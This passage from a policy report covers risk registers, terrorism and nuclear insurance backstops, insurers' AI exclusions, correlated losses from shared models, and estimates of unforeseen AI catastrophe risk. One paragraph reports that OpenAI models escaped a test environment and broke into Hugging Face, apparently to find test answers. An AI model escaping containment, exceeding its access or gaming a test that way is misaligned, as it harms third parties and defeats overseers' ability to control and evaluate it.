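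This is encouraging, but Sutherland led both the scan and the review, and "moderate" is a matter of judgement. The scanners were also looking for trends that had already begun, many of which grow over years and leave traces in scientific journals, whereas sudden accidents come with less warning. Above all, a hit rate measures only the topics on the list. A scan could score 100 percent and still miss the most important development of the decade, so a reader also needs to know how many of the major developments the scan listed.

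The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*, published in January 2020 as Covid began to spread beyond China, shows how a list can be right and still not help. Respondents to its survey ranked infectious diseases tenth by impact and left them out of the ten most likely risks. One could fairly call this a hit, because the report included the risk, or a miss, because nobody reading the rankings would have acted on it.

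### Why false alarms are hard to count

Misses are easy to count because, after a disaster, an inquiry can search the old documents and find that the risk was not listed. No comparable event reveals a false alarm. If a risk is listed with a 3 percent chance over five years and nothing happens, the estimate may still have been right, or the disaster may have been prevented or may come later. The UK removed the entry for Russian gas from its register because the country had reduced its dependence on that gas, so the removal does not show that the warning was wrong.

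The register's likelihood scores offer a better test, though a weak one. Suppose 20 entries are each rated 5 to 25 percent likely over five years. On average, between one and five of them should happen in that time. If none does, the ratings could still be correct, because 20 independent risks of 5 percent each have a 36 percent chance of none happening. Officials would need several five-year periods to tell a register that overstates the likelihoods from an accurate one, and they revise the entries long before then. They would also have to decide whether a milder version of a scenario counts as the scenario happening.

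People often treat a worst case that does not come true as a false alarm. In July 2009 the UK government published a figure of 65,000 deaths from swine flu as a worst case for planning, not a forecast. The pandemic killed 457 people in the UK, and the government spent about £1.2 billion on its response. Critics accused it of overreacting, but the official review judged the response proportionate. Acting on warnings still costs money, and inquiries into missed disasters seldom have reason to add up that cost.

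Judging a register only by the hazards it missed would push officials to list everything, and a department with 500 entries would have little time to prepare for any of them. Officials could make the judgement fairer by recording every proposal they reject or place under review, with the reason and the date. After a surprise, an inquiry could then check whether anyone had proposed the hazard, and so whether the government needs to search more widely or act better on what it finds.

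## Passing losses to the state when insurers withdraw

Private insurers often cover a type of disaster until one very large loss leads them to withdraw, and some governments have then provided a backstop. The US backstop for terrorism is among the best documented.

### The withdrawal after September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US commercial policies normally covered terrorism at no extra charge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Insurers knew of the hazard, since terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, but they underestimated it. Insured losses from the 2001 attacks came to about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Reinsurers bore about two thirds of that, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers and insurers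 then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies.

Lenders often refuse to finance a building that lacks insurance, so the exclusions held up construction. RER's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance* cites an RER survey which found that more than $15 billion of property deals stalled or collapsed in the 14 months before Congress acted. It also cites a White House estimate of 300,000 lost jobs. RER lobbies for the property industry and wants to keep the backstop. The economy was also weak in 2001, so some of those deals might have failed anyway.

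Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with most commercial property and liability policies, though customers can decline it. The government promises to reimburse part of what insurers pay. Congress meant the scheme to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built up enough capital to manage alone.

### How the US scheme shares a loss

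The Treasury Secretary must first certify the attack as terrorism. It must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States (with a few exceptions, such as US aircraft), and aim to coerce the American public or government. It must also cause at least $5 million of losses. These terms then apply:

| Term | Present level |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Certified attacks must cost insurers more than $200 million in a year |
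| Deductible | Each insurer pays losses up to 20% of its relevant premiums for the previous year |
| Federal share | The government pays 80% of losses above the deductible |
| Cap | Insurers and government together pay no more than $100 billion a year |
| Recoupment | The Treasury recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on commercial policies |

Suppose an insurer has $1 billion of relevant premiums and loses $1 billion in an attack. It pays a $200 million deductible and 20 percent of the remaining $800 million, or $160 million. The insurer bears $360 million in total and the government pays $640 million. An insurer with $5 billion of premiums and the same loss would receive nothing, because its deductible would be $1 billion.

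The Treasury must recover money if insurers' own payments fall short of an industry-wide retention amount. For 2026, that amount is $58.7 billion or the total insured loss, whichever is smaller. If the $1 billion was the whole loss from the attack, insurers' payments fell short by $640 million. The Treasury must collect 140 percent of the shortfall, or $896 million, from commercial policyholders across the country, including those who declined terrorism cover.

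Taxpayers carry more of the risk in a larger attack. If insured losses came to $90 billion and insurers bore $40 billion, the government would pay $50 billion. The shortfall would be $18.7 billion, so the Treasury would have to collect only about $26 billion, though it could choose to collect more.

The insured losses from the 2001 attacks were about equal to today's retention amount, so after a similar attack the Treasury would have to recover nearly everything it had paid, plus 40 percent. The comparison is rough because the 2001 total includes life insurance, which the scheme does not cover. But it suggests that the scheme now works as a loan for attacks up to about that size, and as a subsidy only for larger ones.

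These rules are untested because the Treasury has never certified an attack. Insurers earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, not counting captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves.

### The 2014 lapse and the 2026 renewal

Congress extended the scheme in 2005 and 2007 but let it lapse at the end of 2014. The president signed a renewal 12 days later, in January 2015. This lapse was too short to show how insurers would behave without a backstop. The new law gradually raised the trigger from $100 million to $200 million and cut the federal share from 85 to 80 percent. In 2019 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2027.

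In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) for another seven years. Its bill would also have raised the certification threshold to $10 million from 2029 and set deadlines for deciding whether an attack was terrorism. Hermann explains in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* that the Treasury would have had 30 days to announce a review and another 90 to finish it. The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as terrorism, for example, and deadlines would help businesses whose cover depends on such decisions.

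The Senate passed a plain extension in September that differed from the House's version. *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the House accepted the Senate's version on 8 December and sent it to President Trump to sign. The bill would keep the scheme running until the end of 2034. *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Floor Statement in Support of Bipartisan Bill* (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2026) indicates that lawmakers planned to put the House's changes in the annual defence bill instead.

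### Pool Re and the US nuclear scheme

Britain had faced the same problem a decade before the United States. After the IRA bombed the Baltic Exchange in London in April 1992, reinsurers withdrew terrorism cover for commercial property. In 1993 insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a reinsurer owned by its members. Each member pays premiums to Pool Re and bears a fixed amount of its own losses. Pool Re pays the rest from a fund of roughly £7 billion and from reinsurance it buys privately. If both run out, the Treasury lends it whatever it needs, and it repays the loan from later premiums.

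Pool Re collects money before an attack, while the US scheme collects it afterwards. Pool Re also pays the Treasury for its guarantee. It has covered claims from several attacks, beginning with the Bishopsgate bomb of 1993, without drawing on public money.

Even an established scheme can have gaps that nobody notices until an attack. After a terrorist attack in 2017, police cordons closed businesses around London's Borough Market for more than a week. Many could not claim for lost income because their premises were undamaged, and Pool Re's founding law covered only losses that followed physical damage. Parliament changed the law in 2019 to allow cover for losses without physical damage.

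The US nuclear scheme dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would provide only $60 million of liability cover per plant. The government promised another $500 million and capped the industry's liability at the total. The present scheme has three layers:

1. The operator buys $500 million of private liability insurance for each site.
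2. If that is not enough, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this raises nearly $16 billion.
3. Beyond that, Congress has promised to consider further action, but it has not committed any money.

Contributions from other operators replaced the government's $500 million as the number of reactors grew. They also give each operator a financial reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. But operators pay at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

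Insurers paid about $71 million for the Three Mile Island accident, well within the private layer. A worse accident could exhaust the whole scheme. Compensation for Fukushima has passed ¥10 trillion, about four times what the US scheme could raise. After a similar accident in the US, victims would depend on Congress for compensation beyond what the scheme could raise.

### Covid and the pandemic schemes

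When governments closed businesses in 2020, many owners claimed on business-interruption insurance, which replaces income lost while a firm cannot trade. Most US courts ruled for the insurers because the policies required physical loss or damage. Many policies also excluded viruses, with wording the industry introduced in 2006, after the SARS outbreak.

British policies varied more, and some covered closures due to infectious disease. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, brought a test case on sample policies from eight insurers, and in January 2021 the Supreme Court ruled largely for the policyholders. Some insurers therefore had to pay for pandemic losses they had not intended to cover.

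In May 2020 Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced a US bill modelled on the terrorism scheme. The government would have paid 95 percent of insurers' pandemic losses above a deductible, up to a total of $750 billion a year. Large insurers' trade groups opposed it, arguing that private companies could not take on even a small share of such a risk. They proposed that the government pay businesses directly instead. Congress passed neither plan.

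The UK government instead created temporary schemes for particular industries. Film and television producers, for example, had struggled to raise money without Covid cover. A £500 million scheme announced in July 2020 compensated them if Covid delayed or stopped filming. The initial fee was only 1 percent of a production's budget, and more than 1,000 productions used the scheme.

A scheme worth up to £800 million to insure live events attracted few customers. It opened in September 2021, after the summer festivals, and charged organisers 5 percent of the insured value. It paid only if Covid restrictions made an event illegal, so an organiser who lost money because of social distancing or weak ticket sales could not claim. The government closed the scheme a year after it opened.

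### Why pandemics are harder to pool than terrorism

Insurance pools work because most members are unharmed in any one year and can pay for the few who are harmed. Suppose 1,000 firms each insure $250,000 of income. A bomb that closes four of them costs the pool $1 million, or $1,000 per member. A pandemic that closes 600 costs $150 million, or $150,000 per member, and most of the members who would have to pay this have just lost their income.

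US insurers estimated in 2020 that pandemic closures were costing small businesses between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. The property and casualty industry had about $800 billion of capital, enough to cover those losses for two or three months. Spreading the risk across countries helps little, because a pandemic reaches nearly all of them and can reduce the value of insurers' investments at the same time.

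A pandemic loss can still be spread over time, and governments can borrow for decades more cheaply than insurers can. That favours a state scheme, but not one that depends on insurers covering a large first share of the loss. The state also influences the size of the loss through its decisions on closures. A government that has promised to pay for closures may hesitate to order them, or may keep businesses closed for longer because compensation is already in place.

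Price is another obstacle. If the chance of a closure is 3 percent a year, cover for $250,000 costs $7,500 a year before expenses, which few small firms would pay voluntarily. Terrorism cover is much cheaper, at 1 to 2 percent of premiums for the types of insurance in the US scheme.

### The debate over a cyber backstop

The US terrorism scheme can reimburse losses under many cyber policies, but only if the attack meets the certification criteria. According to Hermann, GAO concluded in 2025 that many cyberattacks might not meet them. The attacks may not be violent or dangerous, their purpose may be unclear, and it may be hard to show that the damage occurred in the United States.

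NotPetya would probably not have qualified for the scheme. It caused enormous losses at Merck, but its target was Ukraine, so it would have been hard to argue that the attackers were trying to coerce Americans. The scheme also reimburses insurers only for claims they pay, so it would pay nothing for a major state-backed attack if the policy excluded such attacks, as Lloyd's now requires for standalone cyber policies.

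The Federal Insurance Office modelled a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system and estimated that losses would reach the $200 million trigger about once in 50 to 100 years. But some large insurers might receive nothing, because their deductibles are based on all their relevant premiums, not just those for cyber cover.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a think tank, therefore calls for a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber risk. GAO also suggested that any federal response might need to be separate, with clearer triggers and a requirement or incentive for customers to improve their security. A programme that didn't depend on the attacker's motive would avoid much of the argument over certification. It could also cover accidents such as the CrowdStrike outage.

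However, the foundation's programme would focus on risks that cyber policies already cover, so it could help insurers sell more of this cover but would not restore cover for excluded attacks. The private market is also still growing, with US premiums up nearly 11 percent in 2025, and cheap federal cover might discourage private reinsurers from entering it. The Treasury wants to study catastrophic cyber risk further.

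### Arguments for and against backstops

The strongest argument for the terrorism schemes is that they keep insurance available. Terrorism cover returned after Congress created the US scheme in 2002, and in 2025 three quarters of US policies in the scheme, excluding workers' compensation, included some. The Federal Insurance Office credits the scheme with keeping cover affordable, although much of its evidence for this comes from insurers, brokers and customers who benefit from the scheme. About a quarter of standalone terrorism policies in 2024 fell outside the scheme, so private insurers will sell some cover without federal support.

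A backstop can also keep insurers solvent. If the insurer in the worked example had $700 million of capital, the $1 billion loss would bankrupt it without the backstop, but it could pay its $360 million share with the backstop. This protection matters most in workers' compensation, where state laws forbid insurers to exclude terrorism or limit the total they will pay.

With a scheme in place, insurers can start paying claims under existing contracts while the Treasury works out its share. That should be faster than designing a rescue after a disaster, although governments can design one quickly. In 2020 Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program within weeks of the first Covid closures. The program eventually lent businesses about $800 billion and forgave most of it, including many loans to firms that would have kept their staff anyway.

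Moral hazard is a smaller problem for terrorism than for cyberattacks. The US terrorism scheme makes insurers bear a large share of their losses, and a building's owner has little influence over whether terrorists attack. However, the Congressional Research Service reports that customers typically get 30 to 35 percent of terrorism cover without a specific charge, and an owner who pays nothing for cover can't earn a discount by installing barriers. A company can do much more to reduce its cyber losses, which is why GAO wanted security requirements.

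The stronger objection is that US insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's promise. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that the Treasury will have to pay an insurer $640 million, the promise is worth about $6.4 million a year before any recoupment. Surcharges recover money later, but from every commercial policyholder, including rural shops that terrorists are unlikely to attack. A government can charge for its guarantee, as Pool Re shows. But a congressional committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have required a study of an annual fee, shortened the renewal and cut the federal share to 70 percent.

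Backstops also tend to outlast their original purpose. The US terrorism scheme, originally set to run for three years, is on course to last 32, and Congress has extended the Price-Anderson nuclear scheme, originally a ten-year measure, to 2065. But the government's exposure can shrink while a scheme continues. In the nuclear scheme, contributions from operators replaced federal money. In the terrorism scheme, GAO found that the market had stayed stable while the government's exposure fell and insurers' exposure rose. This suggests that Congress could keep raising the insurers' share gradually, rather than either keeping the present terms or abolishing the scheme.

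### Does any backstop cover an unnamed hazard?

Governments set up each of these schemes after somebody had recognised the peril. Private insurers and reinsurers paid for the 2001 attacks under policies that did not exclude terrorism, and the federal scheme covers only later attacks. Most US businesses bore their own Covid losses or relied on emergency public money. Price-Anderson is unusual because Congress passed it before any US commercial reactor accident, but everyone involved already knew that reactors could release radiation.

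Within a recognised peril, some schemes do cover causes that nobody has identified:

| Scheme | What it covers | Could an unforeseen cause qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| US terrorism scheme | Certified terrorism | A new method of attack could, if private policies cover it |
| Pool Re | Terrorism against commercial property in Great Britain | A new method of attack could, within the scheme's terms |
| Price-Anderson | Nuclear accidents | Almost any cause except war |
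| UK film scheme | Production losses from Covid | No |
| UK live events scheme | Cancellation due to Covid restrictions | No |

The Price-Anderson Act is the most useful model because it defines an accident by its consequence, a harmful release of radiation or nuclear material, so victims do not have to show that anyone foresaw how the reactor would fail. Terrorism schemes depend on motive, so they may cover one explosion but not an identical one with a different motive. The US terrorism scheme is also weak against nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, which could cause the largest losses, because insurers may exclude them if they exclude the same damage from other causes.

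A government could define a backstop by size alone, for example by paying 80 percent of all insured losses above $100 billion from a single event. It would then not need to name a hazard, which is also an advantage for proposed AI backstops. But insurers could still exclude causes that worried them, leaving no insured loss for the government to share. To prevent that, the government would have to require policies to cover every cause, as US states do for injuries at work. Even for those injuries, the federal government shares only losses from certified terrorism, so insurers alone would bear the cost of an unprecedented industrial accident that killed thousands of workers.

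## Insuring losses caused by AI

US insurers excluded terrorism after a single enormous loss, but they have begun to exclude AI before any comparable loss. Since 1 January 2026, insurers that use standard policy forms from Verisk, an insurance data company, have been able to exclude generative AI from their general liability policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the think tank CSIS, says that more than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, mostly using Verisk's three templates. The groups include Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway. By April, regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to the news site The Information.

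Approval gives insurers the option to exclude AI, but some may not use it. AIG says it has no current plans to do so. Other insurers want to go further than Verisk. W. R. Berkley's wording bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover merely because the person suing it alleged that AI was involved. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was working on further exclusions for AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight.

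Unlike an asbestos exclusion, which applies to a substance that insurers already know to be harmful, an AI exclusion removes cover for every way the technology might cause a loss, including ways nobody has thought of. This protects the insurer well against unknown hazards but leaves its customers to bear them.

### Silent cover

Many older policies may cover losses caused by AI without mentioning AI, as they did for cyberattacks. Insurers call this silent cover. If a lawyer files a document citing court cases that an AI system invented, the lawyer's ordinary professional liability policy may cover the client's claim. The lawyer may not know whether the policy covers it until the client makes a claim.

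In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment while the company was testing their hacking ability with their safeguards switched off. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. A review of the incident advised companies to check how their cyber policies define a "user", because a policy that defines it as an employee or contractor may not cover damage by an AI agent. Fenwick, a law firm, warns that insurers are narrowing such definitions separately in each type of policy, which can leave a loss that no policy covers.

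Some of the most widely quoted figures on AI insurance come from companies that sell it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that offers insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Testudo, which also sells AI insurance, counted a 978 percent rise in US lawsuits over generative AI from 2021 to 2025, though growth from a small base can produce such a large percentage. Its figure for the latest year, a 137 percent rise, is close to Wolfe Research's separate estimate of 140 percent for consumer lawsuits involving AI. Stanford's AI Index recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55 percent.

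None of these figures measures what insurers have paid. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that worries about whether AI can be insured will prove exaggerated, because insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies and a dedicated market will develop, as one did for cyber risk.

### Specialist AI cover

A few insurers and agencies sell policies that explicitly cover AI losses:

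| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs below an agreed standard | A limit on each guarantee |
| Armilla | Errors, invented content and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million; the customer must pass an audit against AIUC's own standard |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, some rights claims and breaches of EU AI law | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |
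| Coalition | The cost of responding to a deepfake | Money stolen in the fraud may need separate crime cover |

These limits are small compared with the largest claims. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle one copyright case.

Model developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spends $100,000 a year on OpenAI's models and loses $5 million because of an error could recover at most $100,000 from OpenAI. Customers get more protection against intellectual property claims.

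### Mapping 55 threats against 26 products

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how insurers publicly treat different AI threats. They compared each of 55 threats, mostly from security catalogues, with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, 6 ordinary types of policy and 6 exclusions. Three people independently coded every combination from public documents, with AI models helping to find sources. Where they still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious code.

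| Public position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 17.0% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% |
| None, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% |

Where insurers took any position, 53 percent of the combinations counted as covered. Leung and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because a threat counted as covered if a product's marketing named it, regardless of the contract's terms. The count also gives a small specialist product the same weight as an exclusion that may appear in thousands of businesses' policies. A grid by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, included only the main types of corporate insurance, where AI cover is much rarer. It listed 90 of 112 combinations as excluded.

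Insurers' products do not closely match the incidents on record. A companion paper compared the threats with 3,054 reported AI incidents. Insurers said seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but drift had caused none of the incidents. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products covered it. Drift may cause losses that nobody reports as incidents, so cover for it may still be useful.

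Only one of the 55 threats concerned losses that spread from a shared model to many companies at once. No product covered the combined losses such a failure would cause across insurers. Leung and colleagues consider this the only new insurability problem among the hard cases they examined.

### Why a shared model defeats pooling

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with a limit of $1 million each, and each customer has a 1 percent chance a year of losing the full amount. If the customers' systems fail independently, the insurer expects ten claims a year, and more than 20 in only about 1 year in 670. If all the customers rely on one model that has a 1 percent chance a year of failing, the insurer has no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other.

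| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Bad year to prepare for | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed above average claims | $10 million | $990 million |
| Premium per policy, if capital must earn 8% | $10,800 | $89,200 |

The average loss is the same, but the premium is eight times as high because the insurer has to hold so much more capital. Selling more policies does not help, because with a shared model, ten times as many policies would require ten times as much capital. If the policies were independent, the insurer would need only about three times as much, because unusually high and low losses would partly cancel out.

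Even a small chance of a shared failure can greatly increase the capital an insurer needs. If the 1,000 customers usually fail independently but there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a common flaw hits them all, average claims rise by only about $1 million. But the insurer would need about $1 billion to survive the common failure, and its claims records would probably contain no sign of the danger.

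Three developers supply the models for more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to figures that Trout and colleagues cite. Splitting the policies equally among three models would reduce the loss from one failure to about $333 million, still more than 30 times the average year's claims. Splitting them would not reduce the loss from a flaw that all three models shared.

Real shared failures have been less extreme. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites early reports suggesting that it did not raise cyber premiums much. A flawed model might likewise harm only the customers who use it for one task. But insurers often don't know which models their customers use, so they cannot easily limit their exposure to any one model. Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover far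 more AI losses, but advise them to exclude losses from failures at model developers for now.

### A federal backstop

Trout and colleagues estimate that AI disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. For larger disasters, they outline a scheme like the US one for nuclear accidents. Private insurance would pay first, up to about $500 million, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions, with the government as a backstop. CSIS supports this structure but wants Congress to prepare the scheme now and activate it only once there are better data on losses.

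There are few reactors, all at known sites, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. CSIS therefore wants the law to specify in advance which kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. That would reduce disputes like the Merck case but weaken the protection against unknown hazards. If terrorists used a model to design a pathogen, and the model worked as its developer intended, lawyers could argue that it had not failed. The nuclear scheme avoids this problem because it defines an accident by the release of radiation.

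CSIS also argues that the backstop would cost nothing if AI proves insurable, because it would never pay out. But even in a healthy insurance market, a disaster could cause larger losses than private insurers can cover. As with the terrorism scheme, the government's promise to pay would be valuable even before a disaster, and the government could charge developers for it.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could carry some of the risk instead. With a catastrophe bond, they put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the company that wants protection. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

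AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bonds for AI developers. It assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year, and would want to be paid 10 to 14 percent a year, which is the expected loss plus four to six times as much again. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million.

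The 2 percent figure is a guess, and the fund would cover at most a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. According to AI Frontiers, regulation and growing confidence could enlarge the market to $3 billion to $5 billion. But investors might hesitate, because an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares.

The trigger for payment determines whether a bond covers unknown hazards. A bond could pay out when an AI system gains unauthorised control of a certain amount of computing power. This would allow quick payment, but victims of a disaster that happened another way would receive nothing from the bond. A bond that paid when total losses from AI passed a set amount would also cover unforeseen causes, but someone would have to decide which losses AI had caused.

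### Asking insurers to cost imagined disasters

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose an exercise that would produce estimates before a disaster. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and asks insurers to work out the claims under their own policies, then how much they and the government would each pay. All but the smallest insurers in the terrorism insurance scheme have had to take part since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and release malware against a large cloud provider. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

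An AI version would be cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. It would also make insurers check their policies for silent cover, where a policy covers AI losses without mentioning them. If hundreds of insurers estimated their losses from the failure of the same widely used model, the Treasury could add up the estimates and find a concentration of risk that no single insurer can see.

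The exercise estimates how much a disaster would cost but not how likely it is, so it cannot produce an expected loss by itself. It also covers only disasters that somebody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be far larger than most terrorist attacks and could set off other catastrophes, which would make its cost harder to estimate.

### Could insurers make AI developers safer?

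Trout argues that insurers could reduce the risk of catastrophes as well as pay for the losses. An insurer that stands to lose billions has a reason to inspect its customers, study how disasters might happen and refuse cover to careless companies. Trout therefore proposes requiring each of the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. A developer could not buy this cover from a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the risk would stay within the company. Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly.

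Trout's main evidence that AI insurance can work without a long record of losses is nuclear insurance. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage once in 400 reactor-years, while the Reactor Safety Study had predicted one core melt in 20,000. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout calls the insurers' pricing "remarkably accurate". But at one accident in 400 reactor-years, commercial reactors worldwide would have had about 38 by the end of 2012. They had three accidents that melted at least one core, or about one in 5,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because core damage can stop short of a melt, but it suggests that the insurers overestimated the risk by a larger factor than the Reactor Safety Study underestimated it. Premiums also usually include a charge for uncertainty, so a high premium does not prove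 that the insurer understood the risk.

Insurers lack data on AI losses, but Trout points out that they can test AI systems cheaply, which they could never do with reactor meltdowns. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But a system that handles a million tasks a day could still fail 1,000 times a day at that rate. The tests would also include only situations that somebody thought to try. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, from the Casualty Actuarial Society, adds that agents behave unpredictably and leave few records, so investigators may struggle to work out how a loss happened.

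Cyber insurance is another reason for doubt. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make customers improve their security. Trout answers that even a crude premium, based on how widely a company deploys its models, would discourage excessive deployment. That is plausible, but such a premium would not reward developers for being careful.

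Trout's argument is stronger where a developer could not pay for the damage it might cause. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. On financial grounds alone, it would spend no more than that on prevention. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. If the developer could halve its premium by proving it was safer, it would save $60 million to $100 million a year, which is more than the $50 million that its own liability gives it reason to spend.

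But the insurer would lose the same $2 billion whether the damage was $2 billion or $1 trillion, so it would gain nothing extra by preventing the larger disaster. Trout thinks this matters little, because the same precautions would apply to all disasters beyond a certain size. This resembles the assumption behind the margin ratio, that measures against known risks also reduce overlooked ones. Trout's argument is reasonable for precautions such as being able to shut a model down quickly, but less so when it comes to an engineered pandemic, which may need safeguards that smaller accidents don't.

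Trout and colleagues accept that nobody can insure against human extinction, but argue that insuring lesser disasters with related causes may help control the risk of it. Any benefit against extinction would have to come entirely from prevention.

Insurers' record also gives little reason to expect them to find unknown hazards. Trout concludes that they have priced recognised dangers fairly well but completely missed the scale of the September 2001 attacks and the effects of the Covid lockdowns, though governments and markets missed them too. His proposed cover would apply to specified catastrophes, so it could leave out an unforeseen one. He suggests requiring insurers to search for new threats, but this would help only with those they found in time.

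## Estimating unforeseen catastrophic risk from advanced AI

Insurance for specified catastrophes leaves out the unspecified ones, but at least one well-known set of estimates gives them a line of their own. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, over the next hundred years. These were the figures for human-made risks:

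| Risk | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |

Ord's risk estimates add up to about 15.6 percent without the entry for unforeseen risks, which adds another 3.3 percent. The margin ratio is therefore about 0.2. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.6 even if the other entries are right.

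That is far below the ratios of 1 to 9 that Benjamin and colleagues suggest for new systems, but the two are not comparable. Benjamin and colleagues calculate known risk by adding up the risks of listed accident sequences. Ord's 1 in 10 is a judgement about AI as a whole, so it already allows for failures that nobody has described, and multiplying it by a margin would count them twice. As with an ENID loading, the right allowance depends on what the estimate already includes.

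### A margin ratio on a 2 percent total

A margin ratio makes more sense for an estimate built from a list. Suppose an assessor lists every AI catastrophe anyone has proposed, estimates the chance of each over ten years, and gets a total of 2 percent.

| Margin ratio | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 9 | 20% |

This multiplication works only for small probabilities. If the listed risks came to 15 percent, a ratio of 9 would give a total of 150 percent. Treating the total as ten independent risks of 15 percent gives 80 percent instead (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The same correction barely changes the 2 percent example, lowering the total from 20 percent to 18.

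Benjamin and colleagues' ratios apply only if the known risk is consistent with results from similar systems that have substantial operating experience and full-scope probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). That condition aside, frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, would seem to belong near the bottom of the table, because it is new technology and its developers are in a race.

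AI does not meet this condition. People have used earlier models on an enormous scale, but experience with a model that answers questions is a poor guide to one that runs a company's computers for days. There is also no full-scope assessment to compare with. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, says it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should identify. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts AI with medicine, where the set of things that could go wrong is often well known.

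The range of 4 to 20 percent therefore shows what the ratios would imply, and is not an estimate of the risk. Even the largest ratio in the table would have been too small to correct NASA's 1982 judgement of the Shuttle's risk. An estimate for AI could also be too high, because people may overestimate the risk of a catastrophe they can picture vividly.

### Building a PRA for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to find hazards that a list of commonly discussed threats would miss. The method starts with a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, its connections to the outside world, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors take each item in turn and ask what harm would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level.

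They then break each scenario into steps and estimate a probability for each. In this invented example, the 30 percent comes from a red team, a group hired to attack the model's safeguards:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
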